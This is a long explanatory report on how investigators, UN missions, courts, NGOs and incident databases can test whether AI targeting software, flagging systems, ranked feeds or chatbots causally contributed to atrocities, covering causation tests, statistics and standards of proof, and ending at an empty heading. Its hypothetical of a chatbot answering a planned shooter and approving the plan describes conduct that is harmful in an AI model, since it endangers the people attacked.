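# Establishing whether an AI system causally contributed to an atrocity

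## What an AI contribution to an atrocity could be

An artificial intelligence (AI) system contributes causally to an atrocity when its output makes a difference to what happens. The output could be a suggested target, a list of names, a ranking of posts or a piece of advice. Armies, police forces, social media companies and private individuals all use software that produces such output, and after a mass killing investigators may have to work out whether the software affected what happened or was merely in use at the time. This is hard partly because people nearly always make decisions between the output and the deaths, and partly because those people, and the companies that supply them, hold most of the evidence.

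### What counts as an atrocity

Lawyers generally use "atrocity" for three categories of international crime. Genocide is killing, or certain other acts, committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group in whole or in part. Crimes against humanity are acts such as murder, torture or imprisonment committed as part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, in war or peace. War crimes are serious breaches of the laws of armed conflict, and a single attack can qualify. "Atrocity" has this legal meaning throughout, except where a passage says that it also covers a mass killing by a private person, such as a school shooting, which normally falls under ordinary criminal law.

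Governments sometimes use a looser definition. The *Atrocity Assessment Framework* (2015), guidance for analysts at the US State Department and the aid agency USAID, defines mass atrocities as "large-scale and deliberate attacks on civilians". If a targeting system's error ever contributes to a massacre, the attack will more likely be reckless than deliberate, so this definition would leave it out. Such an attack may still be a war crime. In September 2026 a UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that a US strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, was one. According to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), the mission reasoned that US forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly, so it did not have to show that anyone meant to kill children.

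### Four routes from output to harm

One way an AI system could contribute to an atrocity is through targeting support software, which gathers intelligence and proposes or ranks targets for people to approve. An example is the US military's Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the think tank CSIS, describes the steps. Computer-vision models process live satellite and drone footage and draw a box around each potential target. An analyst checks the label. An operator picks a target, and an algorithm proposes and ranks the forces that could hit it, using measures such as time to strike, distance and fuel. The operator chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same program. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the military added Claude, a language model from the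 company Anthropic, in late 2024. Commanders could then generate target lists by category, such as radar stations or senior officers, rank the targets by importance and get new lists within minutes of a damage report.

So after a yellow box appears, people must still make at least four decisions before an explosion: whether the label is right, whether the object is a lawful target, what weapon to use, and whether to fire. Before that, somebody had to collect and update the maps and intelligence that went into the system.

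How much protection those decisions give depends on how many people make them and how long they have. CSIS writes that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what had been possible before. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an army corps with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell matched a celebrated cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000. CSIS thinks this speed need not weaken judgment. That is plausible, since Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time just getting the data together. But Klare quotes Nilza Amaral of the research institute Chatham House, who worries that approval could become "a mere formality" through automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking.

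A small team may be quick because software has taken over the clerical work or because nobody is checking very much, and a count of targets per day is consistent with both. The figures also suggest that a system could contribute without making any bad recommendations. By multiplying the number of strikes, it may bring about attacks that a slower staff would never have had time for.

Other systems select people instead of places. Journalists have reported that the Israeli army used software in Gaza to mark individuals as suspected militants, and rights groups have described a police platform in Xinjiang, in western China, that flagged residents for investigation and sometimes detention. Officials first decide which traits count as suspicious and what score puts a name on the list. The choice of cut-off is easy to overlook, but it can add thousands of names that no one has considered individually.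 An officer then accepts or rejects each name, others find the person, and a commander or official approves the strike or arrest. Detention involves further decisions, over months or years, about whether to keep holding the person and how guards treat them.

A third possibility is incitement through a ranked feed, a stream of posts that an algorithm selects and orders for each user. The standard example is Facebook's feed in Myanmar, where hateful posts about the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, circulated before and during the army's killings of 2017. Many people's decisions are involved. Authors write the posts, company staff choose what the algorithm rewards and what moderators take down, readers believe the posts or scroll past, some share them, and commanders and soldiers decide to kill. There is usually no single output to identify as the AI's contribution, and a killer who never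 saw the posts may have acted among neighbours who did.

Finally, a chatbot can advise or encourage a perpetrator, as when someone planning a shooting asks which weapon to buy and the chatbot answers and approves of the plan. Most such cases would be atrocities only in the wider sense, since the killer is a private person, although a soldier or an official could ask a chatbot too. The perpetrator makes nearly all the decisions, including whether to ask, believe the answer, get the weapon and carry out the attack. If the conversation sets off an alert, company staff may also have to decide whether to close the account or call the police. Practical advice and encouragement raise different problems for an investigator. The perpetrator may have been able to find a fact about a rifle with a web search, so the chatbot's answer might have made no difference. Months of approval from a conversational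 partner are harder to replace, but their effect is also much harder to measure.

### Who makes such findings

Four kinds of bodies investigate these cases, and they differ in their purposes and in what they can force others to hand over.

The UN Human Rights Council sets up fact-finding missions and commissions of inquiry to investigate grave violations. The UN human rights office, OHCHR, supports them, and its handbook, *Commissions of Inquiry and Fact-Finding Missions* (2015), describes them as temporary and non-judicial. They establish what happened, apply the law to the facts, consider who was responsible and recommend what should follow, but they do not establish guilt. Many have a mandate to ensure accountability, and the International Peace Institute (2017) notes that these increasingly use international criminal law to identify alleged perpetrators.

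Fact-finding missions also cannot compel evidence. They normally claim free access to documents and physical evidence in their terms of reference, but a government can refuse, and investigators must then rely on witnesses abroad, official statements and whatever is public. The mission that examined Minab drew on interviews with 73 people, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026). It wrote to Washington three times and got no reply, according to the newsletter writer Shalev (2026) in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*. The mission's report is not binding, though Associated Press adds that international courts could eventually use it. Such a mission has to persuade, and Rona (2026) concludes in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* that the Minab mission could have said more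 to make its case against the United States convincing.

Courts decide cases with legal consequences. The legal scholars Aksenova and Bergsmo write that a criminal trial deals strictly with individual criminal responsibility and requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. A civil court decides whether a company, a person or sometimes a state owes compensation. Of the four, only courts have real power to compel cooperation. A national court can order a company within its jurisdiction to produce documents and its employees to testify, and can punish a refusal, although governments often resist by claiming state secrecy. International courts can also make requests and orders, but they have no police force and rely on states to carry them out. Missions and courts also influence one another. Aksenova and Bergsmo point out that fact-finding in the former Yugoslavia, Rwanda, Cambodia and Lebanon prompted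 the creation of tribunals, which then gathered their own evidence.

Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) document violations, publish what they find and press others to act. They cannot compel anyone to provide evidence, so they rely on witnesses, leaks and what is visible from outside. Amnesty International (2026), for instance, used satellite images to study how a wall separated the Minab school from the military compound next to it. Such images are good evidence of what a careful planner could have known about a building, but they cannot show which software, if any, put it on a target list. NGOs often end by asking a body with more power to take over, as Amnesty International (2026) did in September when it called for an independent investigation of US-Israeli attacks on Tehran.

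Incident databases are public collections of reported harms involving AI. Their editors compile them largely from news reports and public submissions, so that researchers and developers can learn from failures across many systems. The editors have no power to compel anyone to provide information. What an entry shows depends on the database's rules for inclusion, which *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares. An early definition for the AI Incident Database, one of the best known, covered situations in which AI systems caused, or very nearly caused, real-world harm. The current one covers an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which "an AI system is implicated". This rule is sensible for a catalogue, because editors who had to prove causation first would list very little. But an entry is therefore evidence only that somebody alleged a link,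 and an investigator should treat it as a lead.

Some laws go further and require companies to report incidents to the authorities. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the EU AI Act gives a company ten days to report a serious incident that involves a death. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These duties could eventually produce better evidence about chatbots, but they will do little to help investigators of air strikes, because the EU act exempts systems that serve exclusively military purposes.

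### Use, causation and responsibility

People arguing about AI and atrocities tend to conflate three questions: whether anyone used the system, whether it made a difference, and who is responsible. The rest of this report is about whether the system made a difference, and it covers use and responsibility only where they are relevant to that question.

Use is the easiest link to establish between an AI system and an atrocity, and the easiest to overinterpret. US officials said openly that their forces relied on Maven in Iran, but that doesn't establish whether anyone used it to choose a particular building. Even if someone did, the building might already have been on a list that planners had drawn up by hand, and the program might only have displayed it. Investigators can also wrongly rule out a contribution, because an officer who orders a strike may never open the program but still rely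 on coordinates from a list it generated weeks before.

An AI system can contribute causally to the choice of a target even when a human approves it. The system's role is large if the reviewer approves whatever appears on the screen and small if the reviewer examines the proposal afresh and would have reached the same decision alone, but the approval looks the same on paper in both cases.

Responsibility depends on other things, such as what people knew and what they had a duty to check. The UN mission's finding on Minab rests on a failure to verify intelligence, which is equally serious whether an analyst or a program proposed the school. The mission could therefore reach a conclusion about the United States without settling what AI did, which Klare had called "unclear" a few months earlier. Klare also reports that US officials thought new technology an unlikely cause and blamed "human error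 in wartime". But human error is poor evidence that technology played no part, because someone can fail to update a map and a program can then turn the stale entry into a target. If either had gone differently, the missile might have gone elsewhere. A system can also affect the outcome through a fault that nobody could have foreseen, in which case there may be no one to hold responsible.

Investigators have had much less practice with this kind of causation than with the other two questions. OHCHR tells UN missions to analyse whether the events took place, which laws they broke, whether they amount to international crimes, what their root causes were, who can be held responsible and what measures would help. That list does not include whether a particular tool changed the outcome, and the closest item is root causes.

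## Choosing the causal claim to test

The claim that "AI contributed to the massacre" is very hard to refute, because nearly any evidence fits it. If the software never proposed the target, somebody can reply that it sped up the planning or sorted the intelligence. So an investigator needs a narrower claim that specifies an output, an outcome and an alternative. An example is "If the program had not nominated the warehouse on Tuesday, the air force would not have bombed it that week." A planning document from the previous Friday that already listed the warehouse would count heavily against this claim.

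The alternative is easy to leave vague. "Without the program" could mean that planners worked by hand, that they used older software, or that they used the same program with a correct map, and the warehouse might survive in only one of these cases. *Causation in the Law*, an encyclopedia entry on the website of the legal philosopher John Gardner, gives the example of a stabbing, where one can imagine the world without the stab, with a gentler stab, or with an equally forceful one a moment later. The right comparison depends on the purpose of the inquiry. Planning by hand is the relevant alternative if the issue is whether armies should use such software at all, and the same program with a correct map is relevant if the issue is whether somebody should have fixed the data.

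The investigator should also decide in advance how to describe the outcome. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, criticise rescuing a causal claim by adding detail to the description of the injury, such as the exact time or the pattern of the debris, because with enough detail anything becomes a cause, even the victim's hat. They would usually leave out the time. The time of an atrocity can matter a great deal, since a school is full in the morning and empty at night, but the investigator can account for this by defining the outcome as the pupils' deaths rather than the building's destruction.

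### When two causes would each have sufficed

Under the but-for test, X caused Y if Y would not have happened without X. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, this is by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American criminal and injury law. It is also useful in practice, because if a system passes the test, removing it would have prevented the deaths.

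The but-for test can give the wrong answer when two causes would each have been enough. Halpern (2015) gives a standard example in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if Suzy had not thrown, so her throw fails the test, although nearly everyone would say that she broke the bottle. Wright and Puppe discuss two fires that burn down a house when either would have sufficed, so neither fire passes the test. They add that such cases are not rare. These cases are probably common in targeting, because armies deliberately gather intelligence on the same place from several sources.

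H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré published the basis of a solution in 1959. Wright developed it in 1985 and named it the NESS test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome and would not have been sufficient without it. Each fire is a cause because it formed a sufficient set with oxygen, dry timber and a standing house, and those other conditions would not have burned the house down without a fire. Similarly, if three officers approve a strike that needs only two approvals, each approval is a cause because it is a necessary part of a sufficient pair. The test excludes a fire that arrives after the house has burned down, because its set would have to include a standing house and there no longer was one.

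The NESS test may count too many things as causes. In an example from the entry on Gardner's website, someone sells a killer the gun he uses, though the killer already had access to another. Under the NESS test, the sale is a cause even if it made no difference to whether the victim died. A chatbot's answer is similar if it supplies an easily found fact. The entry suggests that one can defend this verdict by describing the outcome more specifically, as a killing with that particular gun, but this comes close to the trick that Wright and Puppe object to. It seems better to report both that the answer was part of how the killing happened and that the killing would probably have happened without it.

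### A machine and an analyst

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl reach similar conclusions with a more formal method. They describe a situation as a set of variables, with an equation for how each depends on the others. To test whether X caused Y, we change X and work out whether Y changes, as in the but-for test, except that we may hold other variables fixed. In Halpern's 2015 version, we may hold them only at the values they actually had. Billy's rock did not actually hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. Billy's throw fails the test because Suzy's rock shatters the bottle whatever he does.

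In an invented example, a program and an analyst both examine images of a district, and both would mistake a clinic for an arms depot. A commander orders a strike on any depot that either of them nominates. Let M stand for the program's nomination of the clinic, A for the analyst's and S for the strike, each equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Then S = 1 if M = 1 or A = 1.

Suppose the program's and the analyst's nominations both reach the commander on a merged list. The program fails the but-for test because the analyst's nomination would have been enough without it. It passes the NESS test because its nomination, the commander's policy and an available aircraft were sufficient without the analyst. Under Halpern's definition, each nomination is only "part of a cause". If the analyst's nomination is held fixed as it actually occurred, removing the program's does not stop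 the strike. Both would have to change, so the two nominations together are the cause.

Now suppose the program nominates the clinic at nine in the morning, which takes the site off the analyst's queue. She would otherwise have nominated it at two. The program again fails the but-for test, because without it her nomination would have led to the strike. But she never actually nominated the clinic, so A is 0. If we hold A at 0 and change M to 0, there is no strike, so the program's nomination was a cause under Halpern's definition. The NESS test gives the same result.

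In another possible case, the analyst nominates the clinic at nine, the commander gives the order at ten, and the program lists the clinic at eleven. The program is not a cause under any of these tests, though an investigator who later found the clinic on its list might easily assume it was.

The answer to the but-for test is "no" in every case, so the test cannot distinguish a program that started the attack from one whose output came after the order. It is still useful because it shows that switching off the program would not have saved the clinic. To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs to know when each nomination arrived and which one the commander acted on.

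Two complications are likely in practice. The analyst may have seen the program's output before deciding, in which case removing M might also remove A, and the program would pass the but-for test. Or the analyst and the program may both have relied on the same out-of-date database. Then neither nomination was necessary but the database entry was, and the investigator should probably test the causal role of that entry instead.

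Scholars still disagree about how to define actual causation. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, calls Halpern and Pearl's accounts by far the most influential, but he sets out twelve formal definitions, one of which is equivalent to Halpern's latest. Halpern writes that he knows no convincing way to prove a definition right, and that the best hope is to show that it is useful. An investigator's choice of variables may matter more than the choice of definition. If the model of the merged list also records whether the commander acted on one nomination or on both, each nomination can change from part of a cause to a full cause under Halpern's method. An investigator who uses such a model should therefore publish it, so that others can see which assumptions led to the verdict.

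### Whether a human decision breaks the chain

In the example, the commander's decision comes between the nomination and the bombing. Under a doctrine in Anglo-American law, a later human act can "break the causal chain" and free the earlier actor from liability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the later person must act voluntarily, without coercion or legal compulsion, be a responsible agent, and have a motive that the earlier actor did not supply. The later person must also be highly culpable, which usually means acting intentionally, or sometimes recklessly, but not merely negligently.

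A commander who carelessly approves a mistaken nomination would probably not break the causal chain, since the program supplied the reason for the strike and the commander was only negligent. A guard who decides to torture a detainee whom a program had flagged for questioning probably would break it. A school shooter acts intentionally, so whether he breaks the chain may depend largely on whether a chatbot gave him a motive or only information. According to the entry on Gardner's website, the law similarly makes people bear more of the risk for what they give others a reason to do than for what they only give them an opportunity to do. Courts have begun to face these questions in lawsuits over feeds and chatbots.

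However, the doctrine limits liability without implying that the earlier act made no difference. The same entry gives the example of a stabbed man who drowns when a bridge collapses under his ambulance. A court may not hold the attacker responsible for the drowning, but it would still accept that the stabbing put the victim in the ambulance.

The commander's approval also needs a causal explanation. One test is whether the commander would have approved the same building on the other evidence available. Replay, which means running the system again on the original or altered inputs, can help to answer this. Where replay is impossible, investigators can use a less demanding test, which Wright and Puppe describe and Wright favours. Under this test, information contributed to a decision if the person considered it and it counted in favour. The commander could testify to this, but people often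 don't know what swayed them, and a commander who fears prosecution has a reason to exaggerate the software's role.

### Substantial contribution and the UN scale

A score that influenced the commander only slightly would pass Wright's test. Lawyers therefore often look for a substantial contribution, meaning that X made a real difference to Y, though Y might have happened anyway. Wright and Puppe object that "substantial factor" labels a conclusion without explaining it, and that the word "substantial" confuses causation with responsibility.

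This criticism is fair if nobody specifies what a real difference would be, but an investigator can do so in advance. For example, the investigator could test the claim that the program supplied coordinates the planners had from no other source, or that the feed showed the post to at least ten times as many people as a chronological feed would have. Both are claims about a substantial contribution, and either could turn out to be false.

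Substantial contribution also appears in the standards that governments and campaigners apply to companies. The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights distinguish three kinds of involvement in harm. A company may cause the harm through its own activities, contribute to harm that somebody else does, or not contribute but have products, services or operations that are "directly linked" to the harm through a business relationship. Ruggie (2016), who wrote the Principles, explained in a letter that each kind carries a different responsibility. A company that causes harm should stop. One that contributes should end its contribution and use its leverage to reduce any remaining harm. If a company has only a direct link, the right response depends on things like the severity of the abuse, the company's leverage, and whether ending the relationship would itself hurt people.

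The Principles set no numerical threshold for "contribute", but the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, as quoted by the campaign network OECD Watch, require a substantial contribution, meaning an activity that "causes, facilitates or incentivises another entity to ..." the harm, and exclude trivial ones. For technology companies, B-Tech's *Taking Action to Address Human Rights Risks Related to End Use*, from the UN human rights office, adds that a company can cause or contribute to harm even when a third party uses its product to inflict it. So if a company's software wrongly matches a civilian's phone to a militant's, and its customer then kills the civilian, the company has probably contributed. A company whose ordinary cloud storage held the target list may have only a direct link to the killing. The OECD has since published guidance that applies its business standards to AI,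 and according to the law firm Freshfields, companies that follow it could use the same three categories (cause, contribution and direct link) to assess their own involvement.

The scale is useful, but it measures more than causation. Amnesty International quoted Ruggie when it concluded that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had substantially contributed to harms against the Rohingya. Ruggie wrote in 2018 that getting severe cases wrong once or twice is one thing, but that a company's persistent refusal to change makes the attribution of "contribution" inescapable. A company can therefore move from "directly linked" to "contributing" because it ignored warnings, even if its product's effect on users hasn't changed. This is a reasonable way to assign responsibility, but a finding of contribution in the UN's sense does not show how many deaths a company's system caused, or whether it caused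 a particular one. The Principles also treat a company's responsibility as separate from its legal liability.

### What statistics can show about a single case

With a ranked feed, there may be no nomination or order connecting an output to a killing. Investigators may have only statistics, for example that violence was more common among heavy users. The probability of necessity (PN) applies such figures to a single case. It is the probability that Y would not have happened without X, given that both happened. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) works out how precisely data can determine PN.

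Take some invented numbers. In one province, 100,000 men saw a feed full of hateful posts, and 1,400 of them joined attacks on a minority, a risk of 1.4%. Another 100,000 men did not see it, and 1,000 of them joined, a risk of 1.0%. The relative risk (RR), the ratio of the two, is 1.4. Assume that there is no confounding, which here means that the two groups would have had the same rate of violence if both had seen the feed, and the same rate if neither had. Then Tian and Pearl's bounds are

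1 − 1/RR ≤ PN ≤ the smaller of 1 and (1 − r₀)/r₁

where r₁ is the risk with the feed, r₀ is the risk without it, and RR is at least 1. The lower bound is 1 − 1/1.4, or about 0.29. In the upper bound, 0.99/0.014 is far above 1, so the limit is 1.

The lower bound is 400/1,400, or 0.29, because only about 1,000 of the exposed men would have joined without the feed, so at least 400 of the 1,400 who joined did so because of it. The upper bound is 1 because the feed might have kept at home all 1,000 men who would otherwise have attacked, and brought out 1,400 different ones. In that case, every attacker who saw the feed would have stayed at home without it. This would be odd, but it would produce exactly the same figures. The probability that a particular attacker would have stayed at home without the feed could therefore be anywhere from 29% to 100%, and population data alone cannot establish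 whether he would have.

If we also assume that the feed never kept anyone from joining, an assumption epidemiologists call "no prevention", the probability of necessity is exactly 0.29. That assumption may be roughly true of hateful posts, but we cannot establish it from the figures. Some users might have decided not to join because they saw warnings in the feed, or stayed in to follow the news.

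Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required a relative risk above 2 before holding someone responsible. The rule makes sense if the standard of proof is "more probable than not", because a relative risk above 2 puts the lower bound on the probability of necessity above one half. They call the rule conservative. A claim with a relative risk of 1.4 would fail, even though the true probability of necessity might be well over half.

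Confounding is a more serious problem, since men who already hated the minority may have sought out the posts. Tian and Pearl show that combining an experiment with ordinary observation can sometimes solve it, using an invented lawsuit over a drug. Of 1,000 patients who chose the drug, 2 died, compared with 28 of 1,000 who avoided it. In a randomised trial, 16 in 1,000 died with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it. Applying the excess-risk formula to the trial alone gives a probability of necessity of 0.125. But the trial also implies that 28 of the 2,000 patients would have died if none had taken the drug. Since 28 patients who avoided it did die, the two users who died would both have lived without it, and the probability of necessity is 1.

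Tian and Pearl made up these numbers, and real data will rarely be so neat. But social media companies routinely run randomised experiments on their feeds, so an investigator who could get the results might be able to do a similar analysis. More information about people or mechanisms can also narrow the bounds. Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, used measurements of other characteristics, which here might include age or past violence. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses partial knowledge of the causal structure.

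### One strike or the number of strikes

Halpern distinguishes general causal claims, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", from claims about one event, such as that David's smoking gave him cancer last year. An AI system could raise the number of wrongful deaths even if nobody can show that it caused any particular death.

Suppose a targeting staff strikes 100 targets a day and 1% of them are mistakes, so the expected number of wrong strikes is one a day. If software lets the staff strike 1,000 targets a day at the same error rate, the expected number is ten. The software is no less accurate than the people were, and each wrong strike might have an ordinary explanation, such as an old map that would have misled anyone. An inquiry that examined the strikes one at a time might find no fault with the software in any of them, and so miss that it added an expected nine wrong strikes a day.

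Investigators may still be able to link the increase in strikes to a particular death if the targets were ranked. If a slower staff would have hit only the 100 most important targets, a site wrongly listed as a target would probably have been struck anyway if it ranked 20th, but would probably have been spared if it ranked 800th.

To test a claim about numbers, investigators need strike counts and error rates with and without the system. CSIS's strike counts from the Iran war are evidence of a faster tempo but not of the error rate. At 1,000 targets a day, the expected number of wrong strikes would be back to one a day if better data cut the error rate to 0.1%, but thirty if hurried reviewers let it rise to 3%.

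The period examined also matters. If the force would have struck the same 1,000 targets over ten days without the software, it would have made about ten wrong strikes either way, and the software would only have made them happen sooner. During those ten days, though, the war could have ended, residents could have fled, or someone could have corrected the map, so some of the wrong strikes might never have happened. A claim that the system added deaths should therefore cover the whole campaign or explain why one day's extra strikes would not simply have come later.

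## How much proof each kind of body requires

Once investigators have a narrow claim, such as that an air force bombed a warehouse because a program nominated it as a target, they must decide how certain to be before publishing it. The level of certainty a body requires, called its standard of proof, varies so much that the same evidence could satisfy a UN mission but fail in a criminal court. An incident database might publish the claim before anyone had examined the evidence.

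### From reasonable grounds to reasonable doubt

Most UN fact-finding missions use the standard "reasonable grounds to believe". The 2017–2019 mission on Myanmar considered this standard met when it had enough reliable first-hand information, consistent with other material, for "an ordinarily prudent person" to conclude that something had happened. Such a mission does not have to rule out every other explanation. Lawyers usually place the standard somewhat below "more likely than not", although missions do not give a percentage. A low threshold makes sense for a body that cannot compel evidence and whose findings lead to further investigation rather than imprisonment.

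The International Criminal Court, which tries individuals, uses the same phrase for arrest warrants. Its judges issue one if there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that the suspect committed a crime. They need "substantial grounds" to send the case to trial, and they convict only on proof beyond reasonable doubt. The difference mattered in the case of Omar al-Bashir, then president of Sudan. In March 2009 a majority of the judges left genocide out of his arrest warrant because genocidal intent was only one of several reasonable conclusions from the evidence. The appeals judges held in February 2010 that this test was too strict for a warrant, and in July the court issued a second warrant that included genocide, based on essentially the same evidence.

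Civil courts in English-speaking countries decide on the balance of probabilities, so a claim succeeds if it is more likely true than not. Courts in France and Germany in principle require the judge to be convinced, so a 51% probability may not be enough to win there. Criminal judges generally refuse to put a number on proof beyond reasonable doubt. In a criminal trial over the warehouse, the prosecution would have to prove what the commander did and knew, but it might never have to prove that the program made a difference. The program might come up only because the defence blamed it.

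Whatever the standard, a causal claim usually has several links, and the uncertainty accumulates. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the program nominated the warehouse. If it did, there is a 70% chance that the commander acted on that nomination, and if he did, a 70% chance that nobody else would have nominated the warehouse that week. Each link is more likely than not, but the probability of the whole chain is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%, so the claim is probably false. Legal scholars call this the conjunction problem. Courts often apply the standard to each element separately, and scholars disagree about how they should handle the problem. Investigators can avoid it by stating how sure they are of the whole chain as well as of each link.

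A report should also make clear which claim has met the standard. Readers could easily assume, for example, that the UN mission's war-crime finding on the Minab school covers other claims they have heard about the strike, such as those about AI's role. A careful report on the warehouse might find reasonable grounds to believe that the air force bombed it and that air force planners used the program that week, but state that there was too little information to tell whether the nomination led to the bombing.

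### What the International Court of Justice accepted as proof

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that hears disputes between states, has one of the highest standards. For a charge as grave as genocide, it requires "fully conclusive" evidence. States rarely write down an intent to destroy a group. Unless an applicant can convincingly demonstrate a general plan, the court infers this intent from a pattern of conduct only if it is "the only inference that could reasonably be drawn" (Martin, 2026, *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)*). In the Bosnia case, only the Srebrenica massacre met the standard, and in the later Croatia case nothing did.

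The Gambia brought a case against Myanmar in 2019 over the killing and expulsion of the Rohingya. When the court heard the merits in January 2026, much of the argument was about whether judges may rely on other people's investigations. For Srebrenica, the court could use a criminal tribunal's findings. No such findings existed for Myanmar, so The Gambia relied heavily on the UN mission, which Myanmar had kept out of the country.

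Myanmar's lawyers argued that a report deserves no weight just because the UN or an NGO wrote it. Adnan's *From Fact-Finding to Fact-Proving at the ICJ* says they wanted the court to look at a report's sources, methods and quality, and at the investigators' access to the scene. Christopher Staker, who led the team, said judges could not simply assume that an NGO report supports the fact for which a party cites it, according to Courthouse News' *After marathon hearings, world court faces genocide question over Myanmar*. Much of this is good advice, because a footnote to a respected organisation may lead to a single interview or to another organisation's report.

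But Myanmar went further and argued that the court could not rely on the mission's findings at all, because the mission had used a lower standard of proof. That doesn't follow, because a mission that needs only reasonable grounds may still have collected evidence strong enough to convince a court, and the judges can examine the evidence for themselves. Myanmar also objected to the mission's anonymous witnesses and said that the incomplete record weakened the case. The Gambia replied that the gaps were largely due to Myanmar's refusal to cooperate. It also pointed out that the court had given "considerable authority" to a UN report on Srebrenica because of its many sources and its independence. Adnan, a barrister who wrote before the judgment, thought the judges should use the mission's work to find patterns and leads, and test these against witnesses, satellite images and documents from the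 time. He also thought they could draw conclusions from a state's obstruction.

In another dispute, Myanmar complained that it was being made to disprove the mission's findings. Just Security's *Proving Genocide* distinguishes the legal burden of proof, which stays with the applicant throughout, from the tactical choice a respondent faces once the applicant has produced persuasive evidence. The respondent may stay silent, but it is then more likely to lose. The same would apply to an army sued over a targeting program. If the claimant produced a leaked list with the program's name at the top, the army would not have to prove that the list was irrelevant, but it would risk losing if it said nothing. A government that ignores a fact-finding mission risks less, because the mission cannot order it to do anything.

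On 19 November 2026, the court found by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide in 2017. This was the first time the court had condemned a state for that crime, according to *ICJ condemns Myanmar for the genocide of the Rohingya* (the news agency AFP, 2026). Myanmar's government called the ruling unfair and a "great disappointment" (AFP, *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair*, 2026). It cannot appeal because the judgment is final (Human Rights Watch, *International Court of Justice Judgment in Myanmar Genocide Case*, 2026).

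The International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) devotes 54 paragraphs to questions of proof. According to the international lawyer Marko Milanovic's *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026), published on EJIL: Talk!, the judges were somewhat cautious about the UN mission's findings because of its lower standard of proof. But they considered its methods rigorous and, on the whole, found it even more credible than similar sources they had relied on in earlier cases. They gave "considerable weight" to the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), a UN body that collects evidence to the standard of a criminal trial. According to the IIMM's *The Gambia v. Myanmar Case at the ICJ*, the mechanism had given both sides nine analytical reports, 40 witness statements, notes from interviews with two military defectors and an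 affidavit from its head. It shared what witnesses had told it only with their informed consent.

Investigators of AI systems should probably collect evidence for the strictest body that might one day use it, even if they publish under a looser standard. Statements from two former officers could give a mission reasonable grounds to believe that a program nominated a building. A court could later check that finding if the mission also kept the full statements, recorded how each officer knew, and preserved, in their original form, any files the officers brought.

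The court kept its strict tests, but Milanovic thinks it assessed the evidence much more flexibly than before, and that the dissenting judges had a point in complaining about this. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, an online guide to the judgment, the six dissenters had no doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious violations, but they thought forced displacement and collective punishment were also reasonable explanations. Even the majority held that The Gambia had not conclusively proved one of the four kinds of genocidal act it alleged, the imposition of measures to prevent births. The court also rejected, by 14 votes to one, the claim that Myanmar had directly and publicly incited private persons to commit genocide.

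Under the "only reasonable inference" test, AI could help a defendant. Suppose a state has killed thousands of members of one ethnic group in strikes that a program proposed, and another state argues that the pattern shows an intent to destroy the group. The defendant could reply that the program had misclassified ordinary features of the group's life, such as large family gatherings, as signs of military activity. If that were a reasonable explanation for the whole pattern, the claim of genocide would fail. The applicant would therefore want to show that the program contributed little, or that officials noticed its mistakes and kept using it. The court has also clarified that genocidal intent need not be the only intent, and Milanovic explains in the first part of the EJIL: Talk! article that a state can have other aims compatible with it. So evidence that officers relied on faulty software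 would not by itself rule out genocide, because they might have welcomed its mistakes.

### The thresholds NGOs set for themselves

NGOs have no common standard of proof. Many of their reports include a methods section listing the interviews, images and documents behind the findings but do not state a threshold, so readers must judge for themselves how sure the researchers were. Words such as "likely" or "credible" may mean different things from one organisation to the next.

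Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, grades each reported event on an explicit scale. An event is "confirmed" if a warring party has accepted responsibility, "fair" if at least two credible sources reported it (usually with strikes known or likely to have occurred nearby), and "weak" if there is only one source. Other grades cover events with competing claims of responsibility and events that Airwars has discounted. Readers can see what would move an event from one grade to another. But the grades concern who struck and whether civilians died. Hardly any case would get beyond "fair" on a similar scale for the role of software, because armies rarely admit that a program led them to a particular civilian.

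An NGO can also adopt a court's legal test but disagree with the court about what the test requires. In December 2024 Amnesty International concluded that there was a "sufficient basis" to find that Israel was committing genocide in Gaza. It considered the ICJ's case law but warned against an "overly cramped" reading that would make genocide nearly impossible to find during an armed conflict, and it argued that genocidal intent could exist alongside military goals. The ICJ accepted in 2026 that the two can coexist, but that does not settle whether Amnesty's evidence on Gaza would satisfy the court. Readers therefore need to know both which standard an NGO names and how the NGO applied it.

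### The same strike in two incident databases

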